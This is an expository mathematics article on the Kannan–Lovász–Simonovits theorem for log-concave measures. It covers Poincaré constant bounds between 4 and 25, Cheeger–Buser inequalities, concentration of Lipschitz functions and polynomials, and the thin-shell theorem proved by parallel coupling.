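The spectral gap λ₁ = 1/C_P of an isotropic measure therefore lies between 0.04 and 1. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix determines C_P to within a factor of 25, and a computer can find it easily even in dimension 1,000, where the matrix has 500,500 independent entries.

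### From isotropic measures to all log-concave measures

The passage from the isotropic case to the general one takes a few lines. Let X have law μ, with mean m and an invertible covariance matrix A. Then X = m + A^(1/2)Y, where Y is isotropic and log-concave. Given a function f, set g(y) = f(m + A^(1/2)y). By the chain rule, the gradient of g at y is A^(1/2) times the gradient of f at the corresponding point x, so

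Var f(X) = Var g(Y) ≤ 25 · E|∇g(Y)|² = 25 · E[A∇f(X)·∇f(X)] ≤ 25 · ‖A‖ · E|∇f(X)|².

The expression before the last inequality can be much smaller than the final one. For a box with one side of length 100 and all others of length 1, the largest variance is 100²/12, about 833, and the final bound uses this number for every function. If f depends only on the short directions, the earlier expression replaces 833 by 1/12.

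The ratio of variance to mean squared gradient is never more than 25 times as large as for the best linear function. Functions that don't look linear may come just as close to the worst case. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag and Lehec, 2024) compares two cases. Under a standard Gaussian, C_P is exactly 1 and linear functions attain it. If a function's ratio is at least 1/2, a polynomial of degree at most 19 captures at least 90% of its variance. The second case is the measure on the plane with density e^(−|z|)/(2π), where z is a complex number. Its variance is 3 in every direction, so linear functions have ratio 3. The real part of z^k has ratio 2 + 1/k. For k = 1,000 this function oscillates a thousand times around each circle centered at the origin, and its ratio is still about two thirds of that for linear functions.

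### Between 4 and 25

The exponential distribution shows that the universal constant can't be less than 4. *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (Power, 2026) gives this distribution's spectral gap as exactly 1/4, and the upper and lower bounds on the gap are both short calculations. Centring does not affect C_P, so we can use the density e^(−x) on x ≥ 0, which has variance 1.

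For the upper bound, take a bounded smooth function f and let g = f − f(0). The variance of f is at most the mean square of g, which we call I. Since g(0) = 0, integration by parts and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

I = ∫ g² e^(−x) dx = 2 ∫ g g′ e^(−x) dx ≤ 2 · √I · (∫ (g′)² e^(−x) dx)^(1/2).

Dividing by √I and squaring gives I ≤ 4 ∫ (f′)² e^(−x) dx, so C_P ≤ 4.

For the lower bound, try f(x) = e^(ax) with 0 < a < 1/2. The mean of f² is 1/(1−2a), the square of the mean of f is 1/(1−a)², and the mean of (f′)² is a²/(1−2a). The ratio of variance to mean squared gradient simplifies to

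1/(1−a)².

When a is close to 0, f is almost linear and the ratio is close to 1. The ratio is 2.78 at a = 0.4 and 3.84 at a = 0.49, and it tends to 4 as a approaches 1/2. It doesn't reach 4 for any function in this family, because f has infinite variance at a = 1/2.

Taking many independent copies doesn't raise the value, because the Poincaré constant of a product is the largest of its factors' constants. Making the exponential two-sided doesn't raise it either. *On the Poincaré constant of log-concave measures* (2018) gives C_P = 4 for the density e^(−|x|)/2 too, but that measure has variance 2, so its constant is only twice its variance.

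The best universal constant therefore lies between 4 and 25. No paper seems to have narrowed this range since October 2026, or to have proposed a value. The exact constant is known for some smaller classes of functions. It is 1 for linear functions and 2 for quadratic forms. Letwin proved the result for quadratic forms in *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*, and the product of centred exponentials attains it with the function |x|². The upper bound also improves for smaller classes of measures. Bobkov showed in 1999 that C_P is at most 12 times the variance for every log-concave measure on the line, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) uses this to get a factor of 12 for products in any dimension.

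The proof of the bound 25 leaves room for improvement. It uses estimates for the squared norms of certain polynomials. For degrees 1 and 2 the estimates are 1 and 2, which are exactly the values for the exponential distribution. At degree 3 the estimate is 30.25, while a direct calculation for the exponential gives 6. After that, the estimates grow by a factor of 22.3 per degree, and the exponential's values grow by a factor that tends to 4. If the exponential is the worst case at every degree, as it is at the first two, it should be possible to lower the bound considerably. Nobody has shown that it is the worst case, and even if it is, the method might not lower the bound to 4.

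### What the diameter misses

The Payne–Weinberger inequality, C_P ≤ diam(K)²/π², is exact in dimension one, where the function cos(πx/L) attains equality on the interval [0, L]. The isotropic cube is a product of intervals of length 2√3, so its Poincaré constant is 12/π², about 1.22, in every dimension n. But its squared diameter is 12n, so the Payne–Weinberger bound is n times too large. In dimension 1,000 it gives about 1,216, while the KLS theorem gives 25.

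For the isotropic ball, whose radius is √(n+2), the diameter gives 4(n+2)/π², or 406 in dimension 1,000. Klartag and Lehec note that Bessel functions describe the true value. The extremal function has the form x₁u(|x|), a linear function that flattens towards the boundary, where its derivative in the outward direction must vanish. If one writes u as a power series, this boundary condition becomes an equation for λ₁, and as n grows the equation tends to

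(1 − λ₁) · e^(−λ₁/2) = 0.

So λ₁ tends to 1. Keeping the next term gives C_P ≈ 1 + 1/(n+2), which is about 1.001 in dimension 1,000. On a high-dimensional ball, linear functions therefore nearly attain the largest possible ratio of variance to mean squared gradient.

The diameter bound is weakest for the regular simplex. In isotropic position its edges have squared length 2(n+1)(n+2), so in dimension 1,000 Payne and Weinberger's bound is about 203,000. Projecting the simplex onto the line through one vertex and the centre gives a lower bound on the true value. Power gives the general rule that a map which stretches distances by at most a factor L multiplies C_P by at most L². Projection never lengthens distances, so the Poincaré constant of the projection is no larger than that of the simplex.

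This projection has density proportional to the area of the slice, which is proportional to r^(n−1) at a fraction r of the way from the vertex to the opposite face. The distance of a random point from the centre of an n-dimensional ball has the same density, so the Poincaré constant of the projection is (H/j)², where H is the height of the simplex and j is the first positive zero of the Bessel function J_(n/2). In dimension 1,000, H is about 1,002 and j about 514.9, which gives 3.79. As n grows, H grows like n and j like n/2, so the value tends to 4. So the universal constant in the KLS theorem cannot be below 4 even for convex bodies alone, although the exponential itself is not uniform on a body.

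| Isotropic body, dimension 1,000 | Squared diameter | Payne–Weinberger bound on C_P | KLS bound | True C_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4,008 | 406 | 25 | about 1.001 |
| Cube | 12,000 | 1,216 | 25 | about 1.22 |
| Regular simplex | 2,006,004 | about 203,000 | 25 | at least 3.79 |

The Payne–Weinberger value for the simplex is roughly the Poincaré constant of a very thin tube around one of the edges. The tube and the simplex have nearly the same diameter, so any bound that uses only the diameter must hold for both. Their covariance matrices differ, because hardly any of the simplex's mass lies near the ends of an edge.

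Bobkov's bound was an intermediate step between bounds using the diameter and bounds using the covariance. It states that the Cheeger constant of a log-concave measure is at least a constant times Var(|x|²)^(−1/4), which implies that C_P is at most a constant times the standard deviation of |x|². *On the role of Convexity in Isoperimetry, Spectral-Gap and Concentration* rederives the result by a more geometric argument. For the isotropic ball, the standard deviation is about 2, so the bound on C_P has the right order. For the cube and the simplex, |x|² is close to a sum of n independent terms and its standard deviation is of order √n, so the bound still gets worse as the dimension grows.

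The diameter gives the better estimate whenever its square is less than 25π², about 247, times the largest variance. This holds for isotropic cubes up to dimension 20, balls up to dimension 59 and regular simplices up to dimension 9. It also holds in any dimension for long boxes and cylinders that are thin enough, since they behave like intervals. It fails for long thin cones in high dimensions, because most of the mass lies near the base and the largest variance is far smaller than the squared length.

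Neither bound is needed for the ball and the cube, which have enough symmetry for direct calculation. Letwin lists other families for which the KLS conjecture was known before 2026, such as the unit balls of the ℓ_p norms. The bound of 25 is new for bodies without such structure, such as the intersection of a cube with a few thousand arbitrary half-spaces.

### Cheeger's inequality and its converse

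The original conjecture was about surface area, and two classical inequalities translate between the spectral gap and the Cheeger constant h. The first, which Jeff Cheeger proved in 1970 for Riemannian manifolds (curved spaces with a notion of length), is

λ₁ ≥ h²/4.

It holds for every probability measure on ℝⁿ. To prove it, apply the isoperimetric inequality to each set where f exceeds a level t, and integrate over t. For a function with median zero this gives

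∫ |f| dμ ≤ (1/h) · ∫ |∇f| dμ.

We apply this inequality to the square of the positive part of f, whose gradient has length 2f|∇f| where f is positive. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side as in the exponential calculation above. Doing the same for the negative part and adding the two bounds gives ∫ f² dμ ≤ (4/h²) ∫ |∇f|² dμ, which is Cheeger's inequality.

The exponential calculation looks similar because the exponential distribution is an equality case of Cheeger's inequality. If we cut the half-line at a point x beyond the median, the density at the cut and the mass beyond it are both e^(−x), so their ratio is 1. No other cut has a smaller ratio, so h = 1 and λ₁ = 1/4. Peter Buser proved that equality never occurs on compact manifolds, and he constructed compact examples that come arbitrarily close, with diameters that grow as they approach equality. *The equality case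 in Cheeger's and Buser's inequalities on RCD spaces* (2020) sharpens Cheeger's inequality for spaces of bounded diameter and dimension whose curvature is bounded below.

Deducing isoperimetry from a spectral gap requires an inequality in the other direction, λ₁ ≤ C·h². This fails for general shapes. In the dumbbell with a tube of radius ε, both h and λ₁ are of order ε^(n−1), so λ₁ is far larger than h² when the tube is thin. Convexity excludes such examples. In 1982, Buser proved a converse for compact manifolds with a lower bound on their Ricci curvature (a measure of how volumes spread along geodesics). When that lower bound is zero, his inequality is λ₁ ≤ 10h², but with negative curvature it contains a term that grows with the dimension. Michel Ledoux removed the dependence on dimension in 2004, and his inequality in the zero-curvature case is λ₁ ≤ 36h². Log-concave measures belong to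 this case because the convexity of the potential V plays the role of non-negative curvature.

The sharpest explicit form is due to De Ponti and Mondino (2019), in *Sharp Cheeger-Buser type inequalities in RCD(K,∞) spaces*. Their argument, like Ledoux's, follows the flow of heat. Suppose that a set A of measure at most 1/2 starts at temperature 1 and its complement at temperature 0. The spectral gap forces heat out of A. By time t, the amount that has left is at least

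(1 − e^(−λ₁t)) · μ(A) · (1 − μ(A)).

Log-concavity limits how fast heat can leave. The amount is at most √(t/π) times the boundary measure of A, which is what would cross a flat interface of the same area in ordinary space. Comparing the two gives, for every t > 0,

h ≥ (√π/2) · (1 − e^(−λ₁t)) / √t.

The best choice is t ≈ 1.26/λ₁, which yields h ≥ 0.5656 · √λ₁, or equivalently λ₁ ≤ 3.13h². De Ponti and Mondino also state the rounder form λ₁ < πh². The constant 3.13 is slightly smaller than π, which Klartag and Lehec describe as optimal. De Ponti and Mondino claim sharpness only for spaces of positive curvature, where the Gaussian gives equality.

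Inserting λ₁ ≥ 1/25 gives an explicit isoperimetric inequality. For every isotropic log-concave measure in every dimension,

h ≥ 0.5656/5 ≈ 0.113.

The same step with Ledoux's constant of 36 would give only 1/30. Any surface that divides an isotropic convex body of volume v in half has area at least 0.056v. For comparison, the central slice of the cube has area 0.289v.

The conjecture in its original form compares flat cuts with curved ones, and we can now bound the constant in that comparison explicitly. The marginal of an isotropic measure in any direction has variance 1, so its spectral gap is at most 1 and, by Cheeger's inequality, its Cheeger constant is at most 2. Bobkov proved that half-lines minimize the cut ratio for a log-concave measure on a line, so some hyperplane perpendicular to the chosen direction has a cut ratio of at most 2. Since no cut has a ratio below 0.113, the smallest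 ratio for a flat cut is less than 18 times the smallest ratio for any cut. For a measure that is not isotropic, taking the direction of greatest variance gives the same factor, because both bounds scale in the same way.

The true factor is probably much smaller. The interval shows that the universal lower bound on h cannot exceed 1/√3, about 0.577, so the best bound lies between 0.113 and 0.577. With variance 1, the exponential has a larger Poincaré constant than the interval (4 against 1.22), but the interval has the smaller Cheeger constant (0.577 against 1). A measure that is extremal for one form of KLS therefore need not be extremal for the other, and finding the best constants in the two forms is two separate problems.

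### The first Neumann eigenvalue of a convex domain

For the uniform measure on a convex domain Ω, the spectral gap is a classical quantity in the theory of partial differential equations. It is the smallest positive number μ₁ for which the equation −Δf = μ₁f has a non-constant solution on Ω whose derivative in the direction perpendicular to the boundary vanishes there. This is the Neumann boundary condition, and physically it means that the boundary is insulated. If σ² is the largest variance of a uniformly random point of Ω in any direction, the KLS theorem gives

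1/(25σ²) ≤ μ₁(Ω) ≤ 1/σ².

The older bounds use the domain's volume or diameter instead. By the Szegő–Weinberger inequality, the ball has the largest μ₁ among domains of a given volume. Volume alone gives no lower bound, since a long thin box of any given volume can have μ₁ as close to zero as one likes. The diameter gives the lower bound π²/diam(Ω)², but for the isotropic simplex in dimension 1,000 this is about 0.000005. For the same simplex, the KLS lower bound is 0.04, and the true value is at most 0.264 by the projection argument above.

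The variance of the temperature in an insulated body falls at least as fast as e^(−2μ₁t), so it halves within time 12.5 · ln 2 · σ², about 8.7σ², for any initial temperatures and in any dimension. The upper bound on μ₁ implies that halving takes at least (ln 2)σ²/2, about 0.35σ², when the initial temperature is an eigenfunction for μ₁.

The first eigenvalue behaves quite differently if the boundary is held at temperature zero (the Dirichlet condition) instead of insulated. On the isotropic ball it then grows like n/4 and is about 264 in dimension 1,000, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface and heat escapes quickly. Since the covariance matrix of an isotropic ball is the identity in every dimension, the matrix does not determine the Dirichlet eigenvalue up to a universal factor.

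## How strongly do Lipschitz functions concentrate?

Let X be an isotropic log-concave random vector and f a 1-Lipschitz function. With the bound C_P ≤ 25, the KLS theorem implies that in every dimension

P(f(X) − E f(X) ≥ t) ≤ 3e^(−t/5) for every t ≥ 0.

Applying the same bound to −f covers the lower tail. The isotropic cube in dimension one million has diameter 3,464, yet such a function on it exceeds its mean by 100 or more with probability below 1 in 100 million.

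### From variance to exponential tails

Mikhail Gromov and Vitali Milman observed in 1983 that a Poincaré inequality always gives Lipschitz functions exponential tails. *Concentration Properties of Restricted Measures with Applications to Non-Lipschitz Functions* (2015) also credits Borovkov and Utev, and uses a later variant by Aida and Stroock. The derivation needs no convexity. It applies the inequality repeatedly to exponentials of a Lipschitz function f, scaling f down each time.

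Assume that f has mean zero and is bounded (truncation then extends the result to all 1-Lipschitz functions), and let M(λ) = E e^(λf). The function e^(λf/2) has variance M(λ) − M(λ/2)², and its gradient has length at most (λ/2)e^(λf/2). The Poincaré inequality therefore gives

M(λ) − M(λ/2)² ≤ (C_P λ²/4) · M(λ).

Write s = λ√C_P/2 and suppose that s < 1. Rearranging gives

M(λ) ≤ M(λ/2)² / (1 − s²).

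The same inequality bounds M(λ/2) in terms of M(λ/4), with s/2 in place of s, and so on. After k halvings the remaining term is M(λ/2^k) raised to the power 2^k. Since f has mean zero, M(λ) differs from 1 only by a term of order λ², so the remaining term tends to 1. What is left is an infinite product:

M(λ) ≤ 1/(1 − s²) · 1/(1 − s²/4)² · 1/(1 − s²/16)⁴ · …

Expanding the logarithms shows that all the factors after the first multiply to at most e^(1.09s²), which is less than (1 + s)² for s between 0 and 1. The whole product is therefore at most (1 + s)/(1 − s), or in the original notation

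M(λ) ≤ (2 + λ√C_P) / (2 − λ√C_P) for 0 < λ < 2/√C_P.

Bobkov and Ledoux obtained this bound in 1997. *Reverse Hölder Inequalities for log-Lipschitz Functions* (Emanuel Milman, 2020) states it in terms of the spectral gap λ₁ = 1/C_P, as (2√λ₁ + λ)/(2√λ₁ − λ). By Markov's inequality, P(f ≥ t) is at most e^(−λt)M(λ). For C_P = 25 and λ = 1/5, the fraction is (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3, which gives the bound at the start of this section.

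The same argument can give a smaller factor than 3. At λ = 1/5 the infinite product is about 1.72, and Power gives the simple upper bound (1 − λ²C_P/4)^(−2), which equals 16/9, or about 1.78. For large t, taking λ closer to its limit of 2/5 gives a better estimate. In the Bobkov–Ledoux bound the best choice for t > 5 is s = √(1 − 5/t), which at t = 50 lowers the estimate from 1.4 × 10^(−4) to 2.2 × 10^(−7).

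The exponential bound is weak for small t. It exceeds 1 until t is about 5.5, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, 25/(25 + t²), gives a better bound up to t ≈ 19. The concentration form of the KLS conjecture states a two-sided bound of 2e^(−ct). The constant in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* corresponds to an exponent of t/(3√C_P), so c = 1/15 suffices.

### Before and after October 2026

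The tails decay over a distance proportional to √C_P, where C_P is the Poincaré constant. Every earlier bound on C_P therefore gave exponential tails too, but over a distance that grew with n. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (Li and Zadik, 2026) lists the successive bounds. If we set all the unspecified constants in these bounds to 1, the decay distance in dimension one million is 1,000 with the 1995 bound, 32 with Lee and Vempala's, 3.7 with Klartag's 2023 bound and 1.9 with Letwin's July 2026 bound.

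The October proofs removed that last factor of 1.9. This factor grows very slowly with n, reaching 2 at about n = 8.9 million and 3 at about n = 10^35. At n = 10^6, removing it therefore changes the bound on how far a function deviates with a given small probability by less than a factor of two, apart from the constants. It has a larger effect on the bound for the probability of a given deviation. For example, dividing the exponent in 3e^(−10) by 1.93 raises the bound from 0.00014 to 0.017, more than a hundredfold. This is only an illustration, because the July theorem has no explicit constant to compare with 1/5.

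*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* contains an early application. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with p parameters can fit n noisy data points in dimension d more closely than the noise level only if its Lipschitz constant (its maximum steepness) is at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithms. Their proof assumed that the data have Gaussian-type tails. The 2026 paper shows that exponential tails are enough if a measure Q of the model's complexity (roughly p times a logarithm) is at most 61n. For log-concave data, using Klartag's bound would weaken the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of √(log d), about 3.7 for d = 10^6, and the KLS theorem removes this factor. Some condition on Q is still necessary, because when the data come from a product of two-sided exponentials and Q is far larger than n, the required Lipschitz constant is lower by a factor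 of order √(n/Q).

### Exponential decay is the best possible rate

No faster decay is possible for the whole class, because the first coordinate of the exponential product satisfies P(x₁ ≥ t) = e^(−(t+1)). Under a standard Gaussian, by contrast, every 1-Lipschitz function f satisfies P(f − Ef ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t²/2).

| t | 3e^(−t/5) | Bobkov–Ledoux bound, best λ | P(x₁ ≥ t), exponential product | e^(−t²/2), Gaussian |
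|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.7 × 10^(−5) | 1.9 × 10^(−22) |
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.014 | 7.6 × 10^(−10) | 1.4 × 10^(−87) |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10^(−4) | 2.2 × 10^(−7) | 7.1 × 10^(−23) | about 10^(−543) |

The same limit applies to uniform measures on convex bodies. Take the isotropic regular simplex in dimension 1,000, and let f be the signed distance from the centre in the direction of one vertex. The part of the simplex where f ≥ t is a smaller copy of the whole, and for t = 10 it has 1.6 × 10^(−5) of the total volume, almost the same as the value for the exponential.

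The range λ < 2/√C_P is also sharp. The exponential distribution has C_P = 4, so the method bounds E e^(λx₁) for all λ below 1, and this expectation is infinite at λ = 1. Milman attributes the sharp constant 2 to Schmuckenschläger. Lowering the universal constant below 25 could still improve the rate of 0.4 for the whole class, but the rate can't exceed 1.

A Poincaré inequality alone cannot show whether a distribution has Gaussian or exponential tails. The standard Gaussian has C_P = 1, and with only this constant the argument above proves no decay faster than e^(−2t). The Gaussian rate follows from the stronger log-Sobolev inequality, which the exponential distribution does not satisfy for any constant.

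### Weak concentration is already enough

In the other direction, weak concentration of Lipschitz functions implies a Poincaré inequality when the measure is log-concave. Emanuel Milman's *On the role of Convexity in Isoperimetry, Spectral-Gap and Concentration* (2009) proves that, for such measures, the isoperimetric, Poincaré and concentration inequalities are all equivalent, up to universal constants, to a uniform bound on E|f − Ef| for all 1-Lipschitz functions f. Even a tail bound that holds for all 1-Lipschitz functions and tends to zero arbitrarily slowly is enough to imply the three inequalities.

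Tracking the constants in a shorter proof by Klartag and Lehec gives an explicit version. Suppose that for some distance r, every 1-Lipschitz function lies within r of its mean with probability above 2/3. Then the Cheeger constant h is at least 1/(46r).

1. Consider the smallest boundary measure among sets of measure p, as a function of p. For log-concave measures this function is concave, by a deep theorem of geometric measure theory. It follows that sets of measure 1/2 determine h, and that some set A of measure 1/2 has boundary measure at most h.
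2. Give A temperature 1 and its complement temperature 0, and let heat flow for a time t = 1/(128h²). The resulting temperature g still has mean 1/2. Log-concavity limits the loss of variance to √(2t) times the boundary measure of A, which is at most 1/8. Since the variance was 1/4 at the start, at least 1/8 remains.
3. Log-concavity also makes the flow smooth out differences, so that g has Lipschitz constant at most 1/√t, about 11.3h.
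4. A function with values between 0 and 1, mean 1/2 and variance at least 1/8 must differ from 1/2 by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/3. Dividing g by 11.3h therefore gives a 1-Lipschitz function that differs from its mean by at least 1/(46h) with probability at least 1/3. By assumption, deviations of size r are rarer than that, so 1/(46h) < r.

Cheeger's inequality gives C_P ≤ 4/h² ≤ (92r)², and the Bobkov–Ledoux bound gives tails of at most 3e^(−t/(92r)). So a single distance r, at probability 2/3, controls the whole tail. Before 2026, this meant that proving KLS required bounding only typical deviations, not rare ones.

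Milman also showed that it is enough to test functions of the form f(x) = d(x, A), the distance from x to a set A of measure at least 1/2. Up to a universal constant, h is the reciprocal of the largest possible average of such a distance. In one direction the constant is explicit, since the average is at most 1/(2h). The lower bound h ≥ 0.113 from the previous section therefore implies that a random point of an isotropic convex body is on average less than 4.5 away from any given set that fills half the body. For comparison, two independent random points in dimension one million are typically about 1,400 apart. The bound on the average and the tail bound together imply that all but about 1 part in 3,000 of the volume lies within distance 50 of the given half.

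The theorem also shows that the spectral gap of a convex body is stable. If two convex bodies overlap in a fixed proportion of the volume of each, their Cheeger constants agree up to a factor that depends only on that proportion. Milman compares the unit ball with its intersection with a central slab of width 10/√n. In high dimensions the slab is much thinner than the ball, but the spectral gaps of the ball and the intersection are still within a constant factor of each other.

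Without convexity the equivalence fails, as the dumbbell showed, and the proof fails at step 3. A simpler example is the uniform measure on two intervals, from −1 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, which has no Poincaré inequality. If A is the right-hand interval, heat never leaves it, so the temperature stays at 1 on A and 0 on the other interval. The flow doesn't smooth this difference, as step 3 requires.

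A Poincaré inequality also does not always imply an isoperimetric inequality. On the interval from −1 to 1, consider the density proportional to |x|^α with 0 < α < 1. This measure satisfies a Poincaré inequality, but its density vanishes at 0, so a cut there has boundary measure zero and h = 0.

Even without convexity, concentration implies a Poincaré inequality if N independent copies of the measure satisfy the same tail bound for every N. *From dimension free concentration to Poincaré inequality* (2013) proves this by applying the central limit theorem to sums h(x₁) + … + h(x_N). The two intervals do not satisfy this condition. Let A be the set of points with at least half of their N coordinates in the right-hand interval. A typical point outside A needs on the order of √N more coordinates in that interval to reach A. Each of these has to cross the gap of 0.2, so the distance to A is of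 order N^(1/4), which grows without limit.

### Functions that are not Lipschitz

Many natural functions have unbounded gradients. The tail bound for Lipschitz functions is false for polynomials, as *Poincaré Inequalities and Normal Approximation for Weighted Sums* (2020) points out. For example, under the exponential product, x₁² exceeds t with probability e^(−√t−1), which decays more slowly than any exponential in t.

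Some functions are Lipschitz on most of the space. Suppose that f is 1-Lipschitz on a set A. It then has a 1-Lipschitz extension F to the whole space, and the tail bound for F gives

P(|f(X) − E F(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 6e^(−t/5) + P(X is not in A).

*Concentration Properties of Restricted Measures with Applications to Non-Lipschitz Functions* studies how a Lipschitz function concentrates when X is conditioned to lie in A.

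Milman also applies the Bobkov–Ledoux bound to log f, where f is a positive function whose logarithm is Lipschitz. If log f has Lipschitz constant L, the p-th moment of f is finite for p < 2/(L√C_P) and comparable to the geometric mean exp(E log f). With C_P = 25, L = 1/5 and p = 1, the ordinary mean is at most 3 times the geometric mean. On the isotropic cube in dimension one million, such a function can still vary by a factor of about 10^301 between opposite corners.

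For polynomials one needs the Poincaré inequality for higher moments. Write ‖g‖_p for (E|g|^p)^(1/p), and let m be a median of f. Applying the Poincaré inequality to |f − m|^(p/2), with the sign of f − m restored, and then using Hölder's inequality gives

‖f − m‖_p ≤ p · √(C_P/2) · ‖∇f‖_p for every p ≥ 2.

This is a special case of an inequality in Emanuel Milman's 2009 paper. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the last factor is at most 1, so the moments grow at most linearly in p, which is equivalent to exponential tails. If f is a polynomial, one can apply the inequality again to the length of its gradient.

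For a quadratic form f(x) = Mx·x the gradient is 2Mx. The length |Mx| is a Lipschitz function whose constant is the operator norm ‖M‖, and its median is at most √2 times |M|, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Two applications of the moment inequality with C_P = 25 give

‖f − m‖_p ≤ 10p|M| + 25p²‖M‖.

By Markov's inequality, f differs from its median by more than e times the right-hand side with probability at most e^(−p). The tail therefore decays exponentially in t/|M| until t is of order |M|²/‖M‖, and beyond that it decays like e^(−√(t/‖M‖)), up to constants. For a polynomial of degree d, the argument is repeated d times, and each round takes another derivative and adds another factor of p. It stops there because the d-th derivatives are constant. The moments then grow at most like p^d, which gives tails of the form e^(−ct^(1/d)), where c depends on the polynomial.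 The power x₁^d under the exponential product measure shows that the exponent 1/d cannot be improved.

Part of this is much older than the KLS theorem. Jean Bourgain compared the moments of polynomials under log-concave measures in 1991, and Bobkov, Carbery and Wright, and Nazarov, Sodin and Volberg extended his result. Their work already gives tails e^(−ct^(1/d)) for deviations of t standard deviations, where c depends only on the degree d. KLS adds a dimension-free bound on the standard deviation, Var(f) ≤ 25 · E|∇f|², and better estimates for moderate deviations. For example, if f(x) = ±x₁² ± … ± x_n² in dimension one million, with half the signs positive, then |M| = 1,000 and ‖M‖ = 1. For a deviation of u times |M|, the older bound has the form e^(−c√u), while the two-regime bound is e^(−cu) for all u up to about 1,000. Before October 2026, the same argument gave this only with extra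 powers of log n.

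## Is the thin-shell theorem a consequence of KLS or an ingredient of its proof?

The thin-shell theorem is a consequence of KLS and, in a stronger form, an ingredient of its proofs. It says that the length |X| of an isotropic log-concave random vector X in n dimensions typically lies within a constant distance of √n. This follows from the KLS theorem in one line. But Klartag and Lehec had already proved it in July 2025, and the KLS proofs of October 2026 start from the stronger form, so they don't give an independent proof. KLS does give a better bound on the probability that |X| is unusually large.

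### The conjecture, and one line from KLS

Each coordinate of an isotropic vector X in ℝⁿ has variance 1, so the mean of |X|² is n, but |X| need not be close to √n. For example, if we multiply a standard Gaussian vector by 0 or by √2, with probability 1/2 each, the result is still isotropic, but its length is either 0 or close to √(2n).

Anttila, Ball and Perissinaki conjectured in 2003 that this can't happen in the log-concave case. In the form given by Guédon and Milman (2010), in *Interpolating Thin-Shell and Sharp Large-Deviation Estimates For Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, the conjecture is that there are numbers ε_n tending to zero with

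P(| |X| − √n | ≥ ε_n√n) ≤ ε_n.

Most of the mass then lies in a shell that is thin compared with its radius. The motivation was to show that most marginals of X are close to Gaussian. Bobkov and Koldobsky proposed a stronger version, the variance conjecture:

Var(|X|²) ≤ Cn.

This bounds the width of the shell by a constant, because (|X|² − n)² is the product of (|X| − √n)² and (|X| + √n)². The second factor is at least n, so the mean of (|X| − √n)² is at most C.

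Bobkov and Koldobsky also observed that their conjecture would follow from KLS. The function |x|² has gradient 2x, whose mean squared length is 4n, so the Poincaré inequality gives

Var(|X|²) ≤ 4n · C_P.

With C_P ≤ 25, the right-hand side is at most 100n. Applying the inequality to |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz, is better because it gives Var(|X|) ≤ 25 directly.

The true values for familiar measures are much smaller. When the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, Var(|X|²)/n equals E[X₁⁴] − 1, which is 4/5 for the cube, 2 for the standard Gaussian and 8 for the product of centred exponentials. For the ball, the ratio is 4/(n+4), which tends to zero because nearly all the mass lies close to the surface. In dimension one million, where √n is 1,000, the standard deviation of |X| is about 0.45 for the cube and 1.4 for the exponential product.

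### The proof by parallel coupling

Klartag's proof of the central limit theorem for convex bodies gave the first general bound on the typical deviation of |X| from √n, of order √n/log n. Guédon and Milman lowered it to n^(1/3), Lee and Vempala to n^(1/4), and Qingyang Guan to log log n in 2024. By then, the variance conjecture was already known for several special families, such as bodies symmetric under all changes of coordinate signs. Klartag and Lehec proved it for all isotropic log-concave measures in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (2025).

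Their proof starts from an inequality that uses a different way to measure the size of a function. For a function g with mean zero under μ, let ‖g‖₋₁ be the largest possible value of E[g(X)u(X)] among functions u with E|∇u(X)|² ≤ 1. If f and all its partial derivatives have mean zero, then Var(f) is at most the sum of the numbers ‖∂f/∂x_i‖₋₁². This follows from Bochner's formula and requires log-concavity. For f = |x|² − n it gives

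Var(|X|²) ≤ 4 · (‖x₁‖₋₁² + … + ‖x_n‖₋₁²).

The Poincaré inequality would bound each term in the bracket by C_P. The thin-shell theorem needs less, namely that their average stays bounded.

Each term measures how far mass must move when μ is tilted slightly. Multiplying the density of μ by e^(εx_i) for a small ε and renormalising gives the tilted measure. The smallest root-mean-square distance that points must move to turn μ into this measure is about ε‖x_i‖₋₁. For a standard exponential variable E, the tilted variable has the law of E/(1−ε), so each point moves by about εE. Since E² has mean 2, ‖x₁‖₋₁² = 2 for the centred exponential. Summing over n coordinates gives 2n, so the bound on Var(|X|²) is 8n, which is the true value.

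For a general μ, nobody can write down the cheapest way to move the mass, but any reasonably cheap way gives an upper bound. Klartag and Lehec construct one with a random process. Let a(t, θ) be the mean of the measure whose density relative to μ is proportional to e^(θ·x − t|x|²/2). For a starting point z and a Brownian motion B, solve

θ_t = z + B_t + ∫₀ᵗ a(s, θ_s) ds.

They show that the path θ_t has the same distribution as z + B_t + tY, where Y is a random point from the tilt of μ by e^(z·x) and is independent of B. Dividing θ_t by t and letting t grow leaves only Y. If we run the equation twice with the same Brownian motion, once from z = 0 and once from a small multiple of a coordinate vector, we get a random point from μ paired with a random point from its tilt. This is called a "parallel coupling" because both paths take the same random steps.

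These steps cancel when we subtract one path from the other, leaving a gap that grows at a rate determined by the covariance matrix of the measure at time t. By time t the factor e^(−t|x|²/2) has given the measure curvature at least t, and for log-concave μ this forces the variance in every direction to be at most 1/t. The gap divided by t therefore never increases. As t grows, this ratio converges to the distance between the two paired points, so its value at any earlier time is an upper bound for that distance. We can therefore stop at a fixed time and need to know only how much the covariance has grown until then. Klartag and Lehec control that growth with a variant of Guan's technique.

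Kook and Vempala point out that this approach relies much less on spectral theory than earlier work on the thin-shell problem. It does not specify the universal constant.

### The sharp constant 8

A year later, Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, found the best constant:

Var(|X|²) ≤ 8n,

with equality for the product of centred exponentials. For uniform measures on convex bodies they get the smaller bound 4n(n+1)²/((n+3)(n+4)), with equality for the regular simplex. In dimension 1,000 this is about 3,980, roughly half of 8n. The difference comes from the way they derive it. They place the body in a cone one dimension higher, with a density that decays exponentially along the axis, and apply the general bound there. The random position along the axis uses up about half of the allowed variance.

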